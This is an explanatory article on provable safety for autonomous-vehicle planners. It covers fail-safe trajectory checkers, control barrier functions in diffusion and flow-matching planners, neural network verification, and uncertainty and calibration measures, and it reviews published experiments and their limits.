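The proof that the car stays safe from one planning cycle to the next is by induction. At the start the car is standing still, and its fallback is to stay there. Suppose that in some later cycle the car is following a verified trajectory with a fail-safe ending, and the planner proposes a new trajectory. If the program can verify the new trajectory, the car switches to it. Otherwise the car continues on the old one and, unless a later proposal passes, carries out the old fail-safe ending, which the program has already verified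 against everything the other road users were permitted to do. In both cases the car has a safe plan for the next cycle, and therefore for every cycle after that.

The induction holds even if the new plan is bad or the planner doesn't produce one. If the computer crashes, the car can still follow the last verified trajectory, which Pek and colleagues propose storing in a separate redundant memory.

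### Tests with a bad planner and a commuter

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes 127 experiments with a test car that BMW lent the researchers, run on a fenced site over two days in August 2018. For some of them, Pek wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds, wove from side to side and ignored obstacles. In one run, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds, and the car stopped just short of it. In another run, the car swerved into the next lane. When a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, the response depended on which lanes the program was allowed to use. The car braked in one experiment, and swerved onto the shoulder in another where the shoulder was available and the gap was shorter.

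The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments, including some in heavy rain. This is good evidence that a real car can follow the computed manoeuvres and that the method works even with an untrustworthy planner. The experiments can't establish a collision rate for public roads, because the top speed was 15 m/s and every moving vehicle and pedestrian was simulated, so the car's sensors never had to detect one.

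A second study measured how often the checker would intervene in real traffic. Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17-kilometre commuter route near Munich, then ran the checker on the recordings, treating the driver's current input as the intended plan. They report results for the trip with the most interventions, on which the checker verified 6,056 of 6,157 plans (98.36%) and rejected the other 101. They then examined each rejection by hand.

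| Reason for rejection | Number | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | False alarm |
| Failure of the optimisation software | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

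More than half the rejections were therefore false alarms, though they made up less than 1% of the checks. The "justified" group is also defined generously, since it includes 18 cases of high uncertainty in which rejecting the plan was correct given the available information, but the road may have been clear. Only 29 rejections came from something visibly wrong on the road.

A trip took about 23 minutes, so 101 rejections are more than four a minute, which is more frequent than the percentages make them look. Many belonged to the same event, however. The seven at the edge of the map all came from one vehicle turning into a parking area. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

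A generative planner might do better or worse than this driver. If it learned from recordings of people who follow too closely, its plans will do the same, and the checker will reject them as well.

### Pairing a learned planner with a checker

Control engineers have long combined a capable component that they can't verify with a simple one that they can. In the Simplex pattern, a complex controller does the normal work, and a decision program switches to a simple backup controller while the backup can still recover. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, cites the original proposal, which was for upgrading control software safely while the system runs. The timing of the switch is essential, because even a perfectly verified emergency controller can't help if it gets control two metres from a wall.

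Researchers have built several versions for cars. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving behaviour must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. One verifier checks that the planned trajectory is physically possible and obeys traffic rules, and another checks the fail-safe trajectory against worst-case predictions. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff put a safety layer around a planner that learns by trial and error. The layer verifies manoeuvres such as lane changes before the planner carries them out, both in training and in use. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the idea to a large language model. Its checker works through a sequence of driving actions until it finds a pair it can verify, while another process keeps a fail-safe solution ready.

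*SanDRA* also shows that checks on the same plan can give guarantees of different strength. It tests for collisions using reachable sets, but tests for traffic-rule violations using the most likely trajectories of other vehicles. If another vehicle does something unlikely, the plan remains collision-free under the model but may break the traffic rules.

A sampling planner has an advantage here because it can generate several candidate trajectories. Pek and colleagues' framework checks each one and returns the best that passes. Other safety filters correct a trajectory instead of choosing one. Some use control barrier functions, which limit how fast the car may approach an unsafe state.

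Pek and colleagues conclude that developers need to certify only the safety layer and can freely change the planner above it. Their prototype modules have a few thousand lines of code and took 14 to 16 milliseconds per check in two scenarios. The small amount of code is a strong argument for the architecture, since nobody can inspect billions of network weights the way they can inspect a few thousand lines. But the proof covers only the property stated in the theorem. A poor planner under a good checker would still keep stopping unnecessarily, and the perception software that supplies the checker's inputs needs evidence of its own.

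Mobileye describes RSS in *Vision Zero* (2019) as a "safety seal" on a car's decision-making, with mathematical guarantees of safety when every road user complies with it. The proofs support this conditional claim. Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also claim that their full design can meet a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, validated on about 100,000 hours of recorded data. This claim goes further than the proofs because it includes sensing errors. A hundred thousand hours of data can establish failure rates of around one in 100,000 hours. To reach one in a billion, the design relies on separate sensing systems that fail independently, but fog or low sun may affect several at once.

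NVIDIA's arbitration layer, which chooses between trajectories from a classical stack and a reasoning stack, looks much like Simplex from the outside. But both trajectories may be unsafe, so the layer would have a Simplex guarantee only if a verified fallback were available in every state. NVIDIA's safety report describes an "advanced algorithmic safety layer" and recommends guardrails for generative systems, but these descriptions don't specify what the layer guarantees or under what assumptions. Outsiders should therefore treat it as a promising design whose effect still has to be measured.

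### Where the guarantee gives out

If the perception software misses a road user, the check has no reachable set for that person, and a plan that hits them will pass. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. The program can partly compensate for perception failures by enlarging each set to cover measurement errors and by assuming that someone may emerge from any area the sensors can't see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the method to such areas, which include the space behind a parked van. Neither measure protects a child in plain view whom the software fails to detect.

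End-to-end planners make the problem worse. They may not output a list of detected objects, so the developer has to run separate perception software for the checker. If that software shares an encoder with the planner to save computing time, one encoder error can mislead both the planner and the checker.

Critics also say that worst-case reasoning will leave the car unable to proceed. Pek and Althoff acknowledge that purely set-based methods often reject plans, but they point to the Munich figures, in which 98% of a human driver's plans pass when the fallback starts as late as possible. Starting late makes the emergency manoeuvre harsher. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* explains that a gentle fallback takes longer, so the program must predict further ahead, which enlarges the reachable sets and makes the car overcautious. As a compromise, the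 study uses braking at 4 m/s². Stopping from 15 m/s then takes 3.75 seconds, about twice as long as at 8 m/s².

The 33 false alarms over right of way show how hard this trade-off is to avoid. They arose because the checker allowed for oncoming drivers turning across the car's path when they should have waited. Adding the right-of-way rule would remove those alarms, but also the protection against drivers who ignore it. Engineers can decide which matters more at a given junction, but they can't derive the answer mathematically.

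One complaint is that "not at fault" is a weaker guarantee than "no collision". Pek and Althoff say that if a collision occurs, one can prove that another road user broke the rules. Such a proof is useful in court but does little for an injured passenger. They also criticise RSS for assuming that others behave sensibly, yet their own guarantee assumes that others behave legally. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* treats the two as the same kind of guarantee, which seems right. Nobody can guarantee absolute safety, as the car boxed in on the motorway shows, but a guarantee can be much stronger than "not at fault". For example, many drivers slightly exceed the speed limit, and a developer can set the assumed top speed above the limit to cover them.

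The fallback itself may cause harm. When the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff leave out the vehicles behind it, because the law requires those drivers to keep their distance. A sudden stop could therefore cause a rear-end collision that the proof does not rule out. Stopping may also be a bad choice on a level crossing or in a tunnel, unless those places are excluded from the set of safe states. Any fallback also depends on the road having the friction assumed when it was computed. Verifying the fallback against actual road conditions, including following traffic, would address these problems but bring back the problem of overcaution.

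### Numbers a checker can supply

Running such a checker continually produces data, and four measures are worth reporting. The acceptance rate is the share of proposed trajectories that pass. The override rate is how often the car does something other than what the planner proposed, expressed as a share of planning cycles or a count per hour or mile. The two can differ greatly when the planner proposes several trajectories per cycle. If the planner draws six and 90% of draws pass, all six would fail only once in a million cycles if the draws were independent. But the draws, like successive plans, are not independent, so the developer has to measure how often all six fail.

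Both rates depend on the checker's assumptions as well as on the planner, so an override rate means almost nothing without a list of those assumptions. For example, if a planner keeps its car 25 metres behind another at 15 m/s, the checker overrides it under the original RSS values, which require 27.8 metres. Lowering the assumed braking of the front car from 8 to 6 m/s² reduces the required gap to 23.2 metres, and the checker no longer overrides the planner, though the planner hasn't changed.

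The margin to violation measures how close an accepted plan came to rejection. For RSS it is the actual gap minus the required one, so a gap of 35 metres in the example leaves a margin of 7.2 metres. Clearance is a different measure, the smallest distance between the car and any other road user during the plan. A car that follows 20 metres behind another at a steady 15 m/s has a comfortable clearance but a margin of −7.8 metres. Every plan has a margin, so margins can help compare two versions of a planner when overrides are too rare to do so.

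The last measure is how often the car has no verified fallback. If every assumption held, the induction would keep this at zero from the start of the drive. Each case therefore means that an assumption failed: a driver moved outside the predicted area, the sensors picked up an object late, or the car didn't follow its plan. Developers can't get this figure from the Munich recordings, because the human driver carried on where the automated car would have started its fallback. They can get part of it from any recorded traffic by counting how often road users leave their predicted areas. Some researchers instead fit the predicted areas to such recordings, and then the guarantee holds with a stated probability.

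## Proofs built into the plan generator

When an external checker rejects a finished plan, the car needs another candidate or an emergency manoeuvre. Several research groups instead impose the safety condition while the network is still turning noise into a trajectory, so the remaining denoising steps can adapt the rest of the plan to the correction. For example, if the car has to slow down for a cyclist, those steps can also delay its next lane change.

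These methods come with theorems, but only some of the theorems cover the path a car would drive. Others cover just a list of points in the computer's memory, and a car that follows those points may still hit something.

### A margin that may shrink only so fast

Most of these methods use a control barrier function. It assigns a number h to each state of the car and its surroundings, non-negative if the state is safe and negative if it is not. From every safe state, the car must also have some control available that keeps h from falling too fast. Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*, give the limit for a system that acts in discrete steps:

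h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Suppose h is the spare distance to a stopped car, currently 10 metres, and γ is 0.2. Each step must then keep at least 80% of the current margin, so at least 8 metres remain after one step, 6.4 after two and 1.07 after ten. As long as every step meets this condition, the margin never becomes negative and a car that starts in the safe set stays there, a property called forward invariance. A small γ makes the car slow down early, while γ = 1 lets it use up the whole margin in one step. The continuous version of the condition is dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

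Software usually enforces the condition by changing the plan as little as possible. If the planner proposes closing the gap by 3 metres in the next step and the condition allows only 2, the software reduces the 3 metres to 2. Finding the smallest change normally means solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Distance alone is seldom a valid barrier function for a car. If the gap shrinks from 10 to 8 metres in a step of a tenth of a second, the car is closing at 20 m/s. The condition lets the gap shrink by only 1.6 metres in the next step, or 16 m/s, so the car would have to lose 4 m/s in a tenth of a second. That deceleration, 40 m/s², is about five times that of hard braking, so the car meets the condition in one step and cannot meet it in the next. A valid h has to take speed into account, for instance by subtracting the stopping distance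 from the gap, much as the RSS formula does. A program will apply the condition to any function an engineer supplies, so the guarantee depends on someone having shown that the function is valid.

### Applying the condition while removing noise

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought barrier functions into diffusion planning. Its planner starts with a noisy trajectory and removes the noise step by step. After each step, a quadratic program adjusts how every point in the trajectory has moved, changing the moves as little as possible to meet the barrier condition. "Next" in the condition therefore means the next denoising step rather than the next moment of driving.

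A trajectory made of noise will usually have some points inside obstacles, so it doesn't start in the safe set. Xiao and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, finite-time diffusion invariance. A denoising process has this property if, from some step onwards, every point of the trajectory stays safe. Where h is negative, the barrier condition makes it increase, which pushes the point out of the obstacle.

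The proof's weak spot is that a linear α shrinks the violation exponentially without necessarily eliminating it. A point 1 metre inside an obstacle might still be 7 millimetres inside after 50 steps. The proof relies on random noise to carry the point across the boundary. If each of the remaining j steps has probability p of doing so, the point gets out with probability 1 − (1 − p)^j. For p = 5%, this is 92% with 50 steps left and 99.996% with 200. The theorem therefore guarantees invariance with "almost probability 1", but the proof gives no value for p, so a regulator can't derive a failure rate from the theorem.

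The method can also leave points stuck in "local traps". Once a point is safe, the method doesn't let it pass through an obstacle, even for one denoising step. If the early noise puts one point to the left of a parked car and the next point to the right, neither can cross to join the other, so the finished plan consists of safe points with a jump between them that the car can't make.

Two variants address this. The relaxed version initially lets points violate the condition by an amount that shrinks to zero, then runs extra denoising steps. The time-varying version starts with a requirement loose enough for the initial noise to meet, then tightens it to h ≥ 0 by the last step. Its theorem doesn't need the qualifier "almost" because every point satisfies the current requirement from the start.

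Xiao and colleagues tested SafeDiffuser on mazes, simulated walking robots and a simulated robot arm, but not on driving. In the maze, the ordinary diffusion planner cut deep into both obstacles, while the safe versions stayed outside them to within rounding error. The time per denoising step rose from 0.007 to about 0.106 seconds, or from 2 to about 27 seconds over the maze's 256 steps.

### Safe points and a safe drive

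A path can hit an obstacle between two safe waypoints. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If two waypoints that far apart are each 10 centimetres outside a round obstacle with a radius of 2 metres, the midpoint of the straight line between them is 4 centimetres inside it. Requiring 14 centimetres of clearance at the waypoints would prevent this collision. SafeDiffuser leaves the motion between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions.

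The car may also be unable to reach the planned points, because the allowed controls can't produce every sequence of positions. Liu and colleagues therefore plan in controls rather than positions. A tracking controller will follow an impossible plan as closely as it can, but the car then drives a different path from the one the theorem covers.

In *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026) tested several planners on a simulated one-legged robot with a limit on how high its body could rise. All of SafeDiffuser's plans respected the limit, but the robot broke it in 85% of runs. With SafeFlowMatcher, a related flow-matching method, the robot broke it in 99%. These results show that a planner can produce only safe plans and still fail most of the time in execution. The percentages don't carry over to roads, because a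 hopping robot is harder to control than a car.

*Sideslip-Conditioned Drift Trajectory Planning with Flow Matching and Control Barrier Functions* (Lee and Kong, 2026) describes a flow-matching planner that makes a BMW in a racing simulator drift around a track at a requested angle. A barrier correction adjusts each plan so that, at waypoints a tenth of a second apart, the tyres stay on the road and within their modelled grip. Lee and Kong report that this substantially reduced spins and departures from the road. Over 448 kilometres, the car still left the road 41 times, 35 of them at the two steepest angles. Some of the plans involved may never have passed the planner's final check, while others may have passed but failed because the simulator's tyres behaved differently from the model.

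### Constraining the path the car would drive

*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies the barrier condition to a simulated drive, with h defined as the distance between the centre lines of two vehicles minus a safety margin. At each denoising step, the program takes the network's current estimate of the finished trajectory and simulates a controller following it, using an equation of vehicle motion. Throughout the simulation, the program lowers the speed whenever the barrier condition requires it but does not change the steering, so the car follows the planned path with different timing. The program then adds noise back to the corrected trajectory and passes it to the next denoising step.

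The theorem states that from every safe state, at least one speed satisfies the condition. If the program always chooses such a speed, the car stays in the safe set. The proof relies on the fact that a stationary car leaves the margin h unchanged, which always satisfies the condition. But this holds only if the other vehicle is stationary too. The formula for the rate of change of h includes the car's own motion but not its neighbour's, so the proof doesn't cover a stationary car with a lorry reversing towards it. The program updates the neighbours' predicted positions at each simulated moment, which helps in practice but doesn't fix this gap in the proof. The proof also assumes that the car can stop instantly.

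The theorem also requires h to be smooth, but it may not be when the two centre lines are parallel. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes normally have parallel centre lines, though Ku and Lyu treat this case as an exception.

In SafeStreamingFlow, by Jang and colleagues, each step of the flow is also a time step of the drive. The network outputs a target position and speed for the next time step, a simple controller calculates the control needed to reach it, and a barrier filter corrects that control before the car applies it. The filter therefore never has to correct a half-denoised trajectory. For a plan with 696 time steps and 512 denoising steps, correcting every point at every denoising step takes about 356,000 optimisations, while SafeStreamingFlow takes 696.

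Jang and colleagues' barrier condition also addresses the braking problem. Accelerating or braking changes the car's speed at the next step but its position only at the step after that, so the filter applies the condition twice. With γ = 0.2, it first defines ψ = h(next) − 0.8·h(now), which is non-negative when the original condition holds. It then limits how fast ψ can shrink. This excludes states in which the car is still clear of the obstacle but already approaching it too fast. By the theorem, a car that starts in this smaller safe set stays there, provided the filter finds an allowed control at every step. Jang and colleagues point out that they do not prove it always can.

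### Making an unsafe output impossible

Projection, a common way to enforce constraints, moves an unsafe sample to the nearest safe point. If the edge of the lane is at 3.5 metres, a point at 4.2 metres moves to 3.5. For complicated regions, finding the nearest point takes another optimisation at every step, and points tend to pile up along the boundary. *PolyFlow* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids projection by changing what the network can output.

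PolyFlow works inside a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. At each step, the network outputs a direction, and the program calculates where a ray in that direction meets the boundary. The network then outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, and the sample moves that fraction of the way to the boundary. For example, if the sample is 1 metre across the lane, the edge is at 3.5 metres and the fraction is 0.4, the sample moves to 2 metres. A sample that starts inside the lane cannot leave it, however badly the network has been trained.

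The theorem behind this concerns the training target of a flow network, which is an average of the example motions. If every example stays in a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the average does too. The road around a stopped van is not convex, because a straight line from one side of the van to the other goes through it. Ma and colleagues handle mazes by dividing the free space into a chain of convex corridors. On a road, another program would have to choose the corridor first, and so would make the choice between left and right that developers wanted a generative planner to make.

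### Allowing for hostile drivers

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the other driver's movements, which the PC-Diffuser proof lacks. It calculates a value V for each combination of relative position, heading and the two speeds. V is the smallest margin over the next second if the car does its best to keep away and the other driver acts as dangerously as the stated limits allow. Computing V on a grid of about 41 million points takes around three hours, after which the car only has to look up values.

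While sampling, the planner penalises plans that enter states with negative V. Just before the car acts, a filter changes the control so that V cannot fall too fast, even if the other driver makes the worst permitted move at that instant. The filter may relax this condition when no control satisfies it, and the paper gives no numbered theorem for the complete system.

The simulation uses a quarter-scale road and sets narrow limits on the other drivers, who can turn at up to 10 degrees per second and accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². The car itself has the same braking limit, so it needs two seconds to stop from 2 m/s, but V covers only the next second. A state that counts as safe may therefore already make a collision unavoidable. DualShield's sampler draws 2,000 candidate control sequences per denoising step and weights them with a cost function, rather than using a trained network. A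 developer could use the same filter with a learned planner, but the published trials don't test this.

### What the tests found

| Method | Test and measure | Comparison planner | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-Diffuser | 68 simulated traffic scenes, collisions | 100% | 10.3% |
| DualShield | 100 simulated U-turns, collisions | 10% | 0% |
| SafeStreamingFlow | Simulated Budapest racetrack, runs with a violation | 97% | 20% |
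| PolyFlow | Maze with ten sampling steps, safe paths | 84.5% | 100% |

Only PC-Diffuser and DualShield were tested with other traffic, and none of the methods was tested on a real car. Ku and Lyu tested PC-Diffuser in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded city driving, using every scene from one test set in which the original planner crashed. The original planner's 100% collision rate is therefore a result of how the scenes were chosen, and a planner that samples at random might do a little better on a second attempt even if unchanged. The improvement is still far too large to be luck. Rival methods, including all three versions of SafeDiffuser, collided in 74% to 89% of the scenes. PC-Diffuser had seven collisions, which Ku and Lyu attribute mainly to simulated drivers swarming around the car. Because there were so few scenes, the 95% interval for its collision rate runs from about 5% to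 20%.

DualShield had no collisions in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3% if the trials were independent. They were not quite independent, because Yang and colleagues ran ten trials in each of ten configurations. A competing method with a similar filter also had no collisions but completed only 80% of the U-turns, against 100% for DualShield, so DualShield improved on it in efficiency.

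In the racing tests, every SafeStreamingFlow plan satisfied its barriers, but 20% of the Budapest runs violated them in execution. The planner had generated the whole lap in advance and did not correct it using the car's measured position. On a second track, Catalunya, there were no violations with or without the filter, so that result is little evidence of the filter's effect. In a simulated warehouse test that did feed back the measured position, the violation rate was 1%, against 19% for SafeDiffuser. But RRT*, a conventional search algorithm that used a map, had no violations and reached its goal slightly more often.

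Planning speed is a problem for both methods tested in traffic. PC-Diffuser takes five times as long as the original planner and produces two plans a second, so a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres between plans. DualShield takes 0.78 seconds to plan each tenth of a second of driving.

### Where the assumptions give out

Most of these guarantees depend on knowing how other road users will move. PC-Diffuser takes its forecasts from the same diffusion model that plans the car's path, and uses them to decide which nearby road users the filter should consider. If the model wrongly predicts that a van will stay in its lane, the filter may ignore the van. DualShield replaces the forecast with a limit on what the van can do, which is safer if the limit is right. Stationary obstacles don't need forecasts, which is one reason why results from mazes look so good.

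There may also be no correction. If a lorry closes in from behind while the car approaches a queue, one barrier requires speeding up and the other requires braking. RSS avoids this conflict by never requiring a car to speed up. DualShield has a similar gap because it calculates V for one other vehicle at a time. Even if a safe control exists for each of two vehicles separately, there may be none that is safe for both. PC-Diffuser, DualShield and the drift planner all include slack variables, which let the program break the condition, with a large penalty, when it has no alternative. This keeps the software running, but the theorem doesn't apply while the slack is above zero.

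Infeasibility is common enough to affect results. When Ma and colleagues ran the three versions of SafeDiffuser in their maze, 98%, 34% and 94.5% of the paths were safe. They explain that as the number of obstacles grows, barrier methods often find no solution and have to use slack. With ten denoising steps, the time-varying version, which has the strongest theorem of the three, produced no safe paths. The proof assumes many small steps, so it gives little assurance about a planner that takes ten large ones to save time.

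Even a successful correction can make the driving worse by pushing the plan away from the training data. In one left turn described by Ku and Lyu, a rival filter avoided a collision by steering into the oncoming lane. PC-Diffuser prevents this by not letting the correction change the steering, but then the car can't swerve when it is too late to brake. PolyFlow matched the expert data better than the other constrained methods on four of five robot tasks. On the fifth, where every sample from the unconstrained model broke the constraints, PolyFlow matched the data worst, with a mismatch 5.3 times that of the unconstrained model. No method can both obey constraints and stay close to a model when the constraints forbid nearly everything the model has learned.

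Correcting the plan during denoising is supposed to reduce this distortion. When Ku and Lyu applied their filter only once, at the end, the collision rate was 16.9% instead of 10.3%. The difference is four or five scenes out of 68, so it could be chance. Filtering once was more than three times faster. On this evidence, a developer short of computing time could reasonably run the same filter after the generator.

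Replanning is also a problem, because PC-Diffuser's argument covers only the simulated drive within one plan, given one set of forecasts. If the vehicle ahead brakes unexpectedly, the next planning cycle may start in a state where no available speed is safe. Pek and Althoff's external checker avoids this by keeping a verified emergency manoeuvre from the previous cycle, but PC-Diffuser has no such fallback. SafeStreamingFlow and DualShield filter every control the car applies, so their arguments still hold after replanning as long as a safe control always exists. In the largest maze Jang and colleagues tested, their filter occasionally had no solution, and a few runs broke the barrier.

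The safest arrangement at present is probably to improve the plans with a method like PC-Diffuser and guarantee them with an external checker that has a stored fallback. The checker would then have to intervene less often, and its proof wouldn't depend on the generator's.

### The size of the correction

The size of a barrier filter's correction is also a useful trust measure. If the planner proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² and the filter changes this to braking at 3 m/s², the correction is 4 m/s². If two versions of a planner both avoid collisions after filtering, the one that needed smaller corrections in the same scenes had learned safer driving. A sudden rise in corrections after a fleet moves to a new city would suggest distribution shift before any crash occurred.

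Developers should report the largest corrections and how often they occur as well as the average correction, because a planner that needs one correction of 8 m/s² an hour and no others has a tiny average. Steering and speed corrections need separate figures because they have different units. For methods that correct at every denoising step, only the corrections at the last steps are informative, since the early ones correct noise.

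Slack use should be reported separately because it shows how often the guarantee lapsed. Ku and Lyu found that the share of cases in which their program used slack fell steadily during denoising, which suggests that the network was moving towards plans that needed less relaxation. When the program made a single correction at the end, the share was about 2.5 percentage points higher than in the first step of the version that made repeated corrections.

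Like an override rate, the size of the correction depends on the filter's settings and on perception. With a more conservative setting of γ, the filter makes larger corrections to the same planner's output, and it makes no correction for a pedestrian the software fails to detect.

### Verifying the network itself

Neural-network verification aims to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a stated range, before the network is installed. Filters instead correct the network's output, without relying on the network to be right. The main verification technique is bound propagation, in which a program calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron can take, one layer at a time.

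Suppose a small network takes a gap x in metres and outputs a braking rate in m/s². It has two hidden neurons, a = max(0, x − 11) and b = max(0, 11 − x), and its output is a + b. An engineer wants to prove that braking stays below 1.5 m/s² for gaps between 10 and 12 metres. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1 over this range, so adding their separate bounds gives an upper bound of 2, and the proof fails. That bound is correct but loose, because a and b are never positive at the same time and the true maximum is 1. Splitting the range at 11 metres makes the proof work, because one neuron is always zero in each half, so the output can't exceed 1.

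Splitting takes a lot of computation in large networks. Each neuron that may be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce a billion. Modern verifiers use tighter bounds that track how neurons depend on one another, and split only where necessary.

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. One long-standing benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose test networks have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. The contest has also included much larger image classifiers, but for these the task is typically to prove that small changes to one image don't change the label. Such a proof can show that slight noise won't alter the network's answer for one photograph of a stop sign, but not that the network recognises stop signs.

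A large generative planner is much harder to verify. Alpamayo 2 Super has more than 34 billion parameters, and a verifier would have to carry its bounds through the diffusion decoder ten times, and they would get looser at each pass. The inputs are also hard to specify. An engineer can describe "a gap between 10 and 12 metres" as a range of numbers, but nobody knows how to describe every camera image in which a child is about to step into the road.

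The random noise is also an input, and its values are unbounded. A planner that outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature starts from 128 random numbers. If a proof covers each number up to three standard deviations, at least one number will fall outside that range in about 29% of draws. Covering five standard deviations would include more than 99.99% of draws, but the wider range makes the bounds looser and the proof less likely to succeed. Verification is more realistic for small learned components, such as a network that ranks candidate trajectories using a few measured distances and speeds.

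## The planner's own confidence

Nobody can yet verify a large generative planner before it goes into a car, so engineers also look for signs of trouble while it runs. If the planner gave a dependable warning that its next plan was likely to be bad, the car could slow down or ask a remote operator for help. Many possible warnings need little extra computation, because the computer already produces the necessary numbers while planning. But these numbers describe the network, and only testing can show whether they also track danger on the road.

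### Spread among samples

The simplest signal is how much the planner's samples differ. Suppose an engineer draws 20 trajectories for the scene with the stopped van. Ten pull out and end 3.5 metres to the side, and ten wait in the lane. The standard deviation of the sideways position is 1.75 metres, which looks like serious doubt, though all 20 trajectories may be good driving. Suppose instead that the network fails to detect a pedestrian on an otherwise empty street. All 20 samples go straight on and hit the pedestrian, yet the spread is close to zero.

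Spread therefore mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Some comes from the scene, which may allow several good options, and some from gaps in what the network has learned. More training data would reduce only the second kind. Spread also depends on settings unrelated to either kind. Lowering the sampling temperature shrinks it, and the Parma planner has no spread because it starts every run from zero.

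Grouping the samples by manoeuvre and measuring the spread within each group helps a little, since a mix of pulling out and waiting no longer counts as disagreement. An engineer can also measure the samples' consequences, such as the share that pass within half a metre of another road user. This measure ignores harmless differences, but it fails if the software hasn't detected the road user.

An ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty more directly. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starts and compare their distributions over the possible manoeuvres. The comparison uses entropy, H, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. If p̄ is the average of the networks' distributions, then

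H(p̄) = average of the networks' own entropies + disagreement between them.

Suppose four networks each assign probabilities to two options, pulling out and waiting. If every network gives both options 50%, H(p̄) is 1 bit, the average entropy is also 1 bit, and the disagreement is zero. If two networks are certain of pulling out and the other two are certain of waiting, H(p̄) is still 1 bit, but the average entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 1 bit. Samples pooled from all four networks would look the same in both cases.

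Four networks need about four times the computing of one, and the full Alpamayo 2 Super is already too large for the car. The networks also share their training data, so if the demonstrations cut corners, as the Parma ones did, the four networks' plans will probably all cut corners too.

Evidential networks are designed to make the same separation with a single network. The network outputs a count of evidence for each option, and the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Counts of 1 and 1 give each option 50%, and so do counts of 50 and 50, but the second pair represents much more evidence. A common uncertainty score divides the number of options by the total count, which gives 1 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. However, the counts are learned outputs, and nothing guarantees that they will fall in an unfamiliar scene, where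 an engineer most needs them to.

### Scoring a confidence score

To compare such signals, engineers convert each one into a probability that the plan is safe and check it against what happened. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts plans into groups with similar stated probabilities, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

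ECE = Σ (plans in group / all plans) × |stated probability − observed share that were safe|.

Suppose a planner gives 80 of 100 plans a 95% chance of being safe, and 85% of them are safe. It gives the other 20 a 60% chance, and 60% of them are safe. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

Three other measures are common. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that a plan is safe and y is 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe plan scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. If the car follows only the plans with the highest scores, a risk-coverage curve plots the share of those plans that are unsafe against coverage, the share of all plans that the car follows.

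In the example, 80 of the 100 plans are safe, so a program that ignores the planner's ratings and gives every plan an 80% chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated.

| Measure | Planner's ratings | Constant 80% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe share when the car follows 80 plans | 15% | 20% |

The constant has the better ECE but can't be used to pick out a dangerous plan. The Brier scores are almost equal because this measure reflects both calibration and the ability to tell plans apart, and the constant's advantage in the first nearly offsets its disadvantage in the second. If the developer corrects the 95% rating to 85%, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.150. The AUROC stays at 0.625 because the correction doesn't change the order of the plans or add information to the score.

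### Signals from inside the network

If a planner generates its trajectory as tokens, the entropy of its next-token probabilities is a readily available signal of its uncertainty. Planners that use flow matching don't produce these probabilities for their trajectories, though a vision-language-action model still produces them for its written reasoning.

Each plan contains many tokens, and averaging their entropies can hide a brief rise. Suppose a run of 600 steps has an entropy of 0.5 throughout, except for 30 consecutive steps before a crash, when it rises to 2. The average is 0.575, so a harmless run with a steady entropy of 0.6 would look more worrying. Using the highest average over any 60 consecutive steps instead gives the run with the crash a score of 1.25, while the harmless run still scores 0.6.

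*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this on a robot arm. They ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on simulated household tasks and tried to predict from its entropy which runs would fail. On the ten longest tasks, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Scoring each run by its highest 70-step average raised the AUROC to 0.699. It reached 0.838 when they also gave more weight to moments when the arm's commands reversed direction and tuned the weight of each axis of movement. Using only the highest entropy value in each run was worse than averaging the whole run, because successful runs also had brief, harmless spikes.

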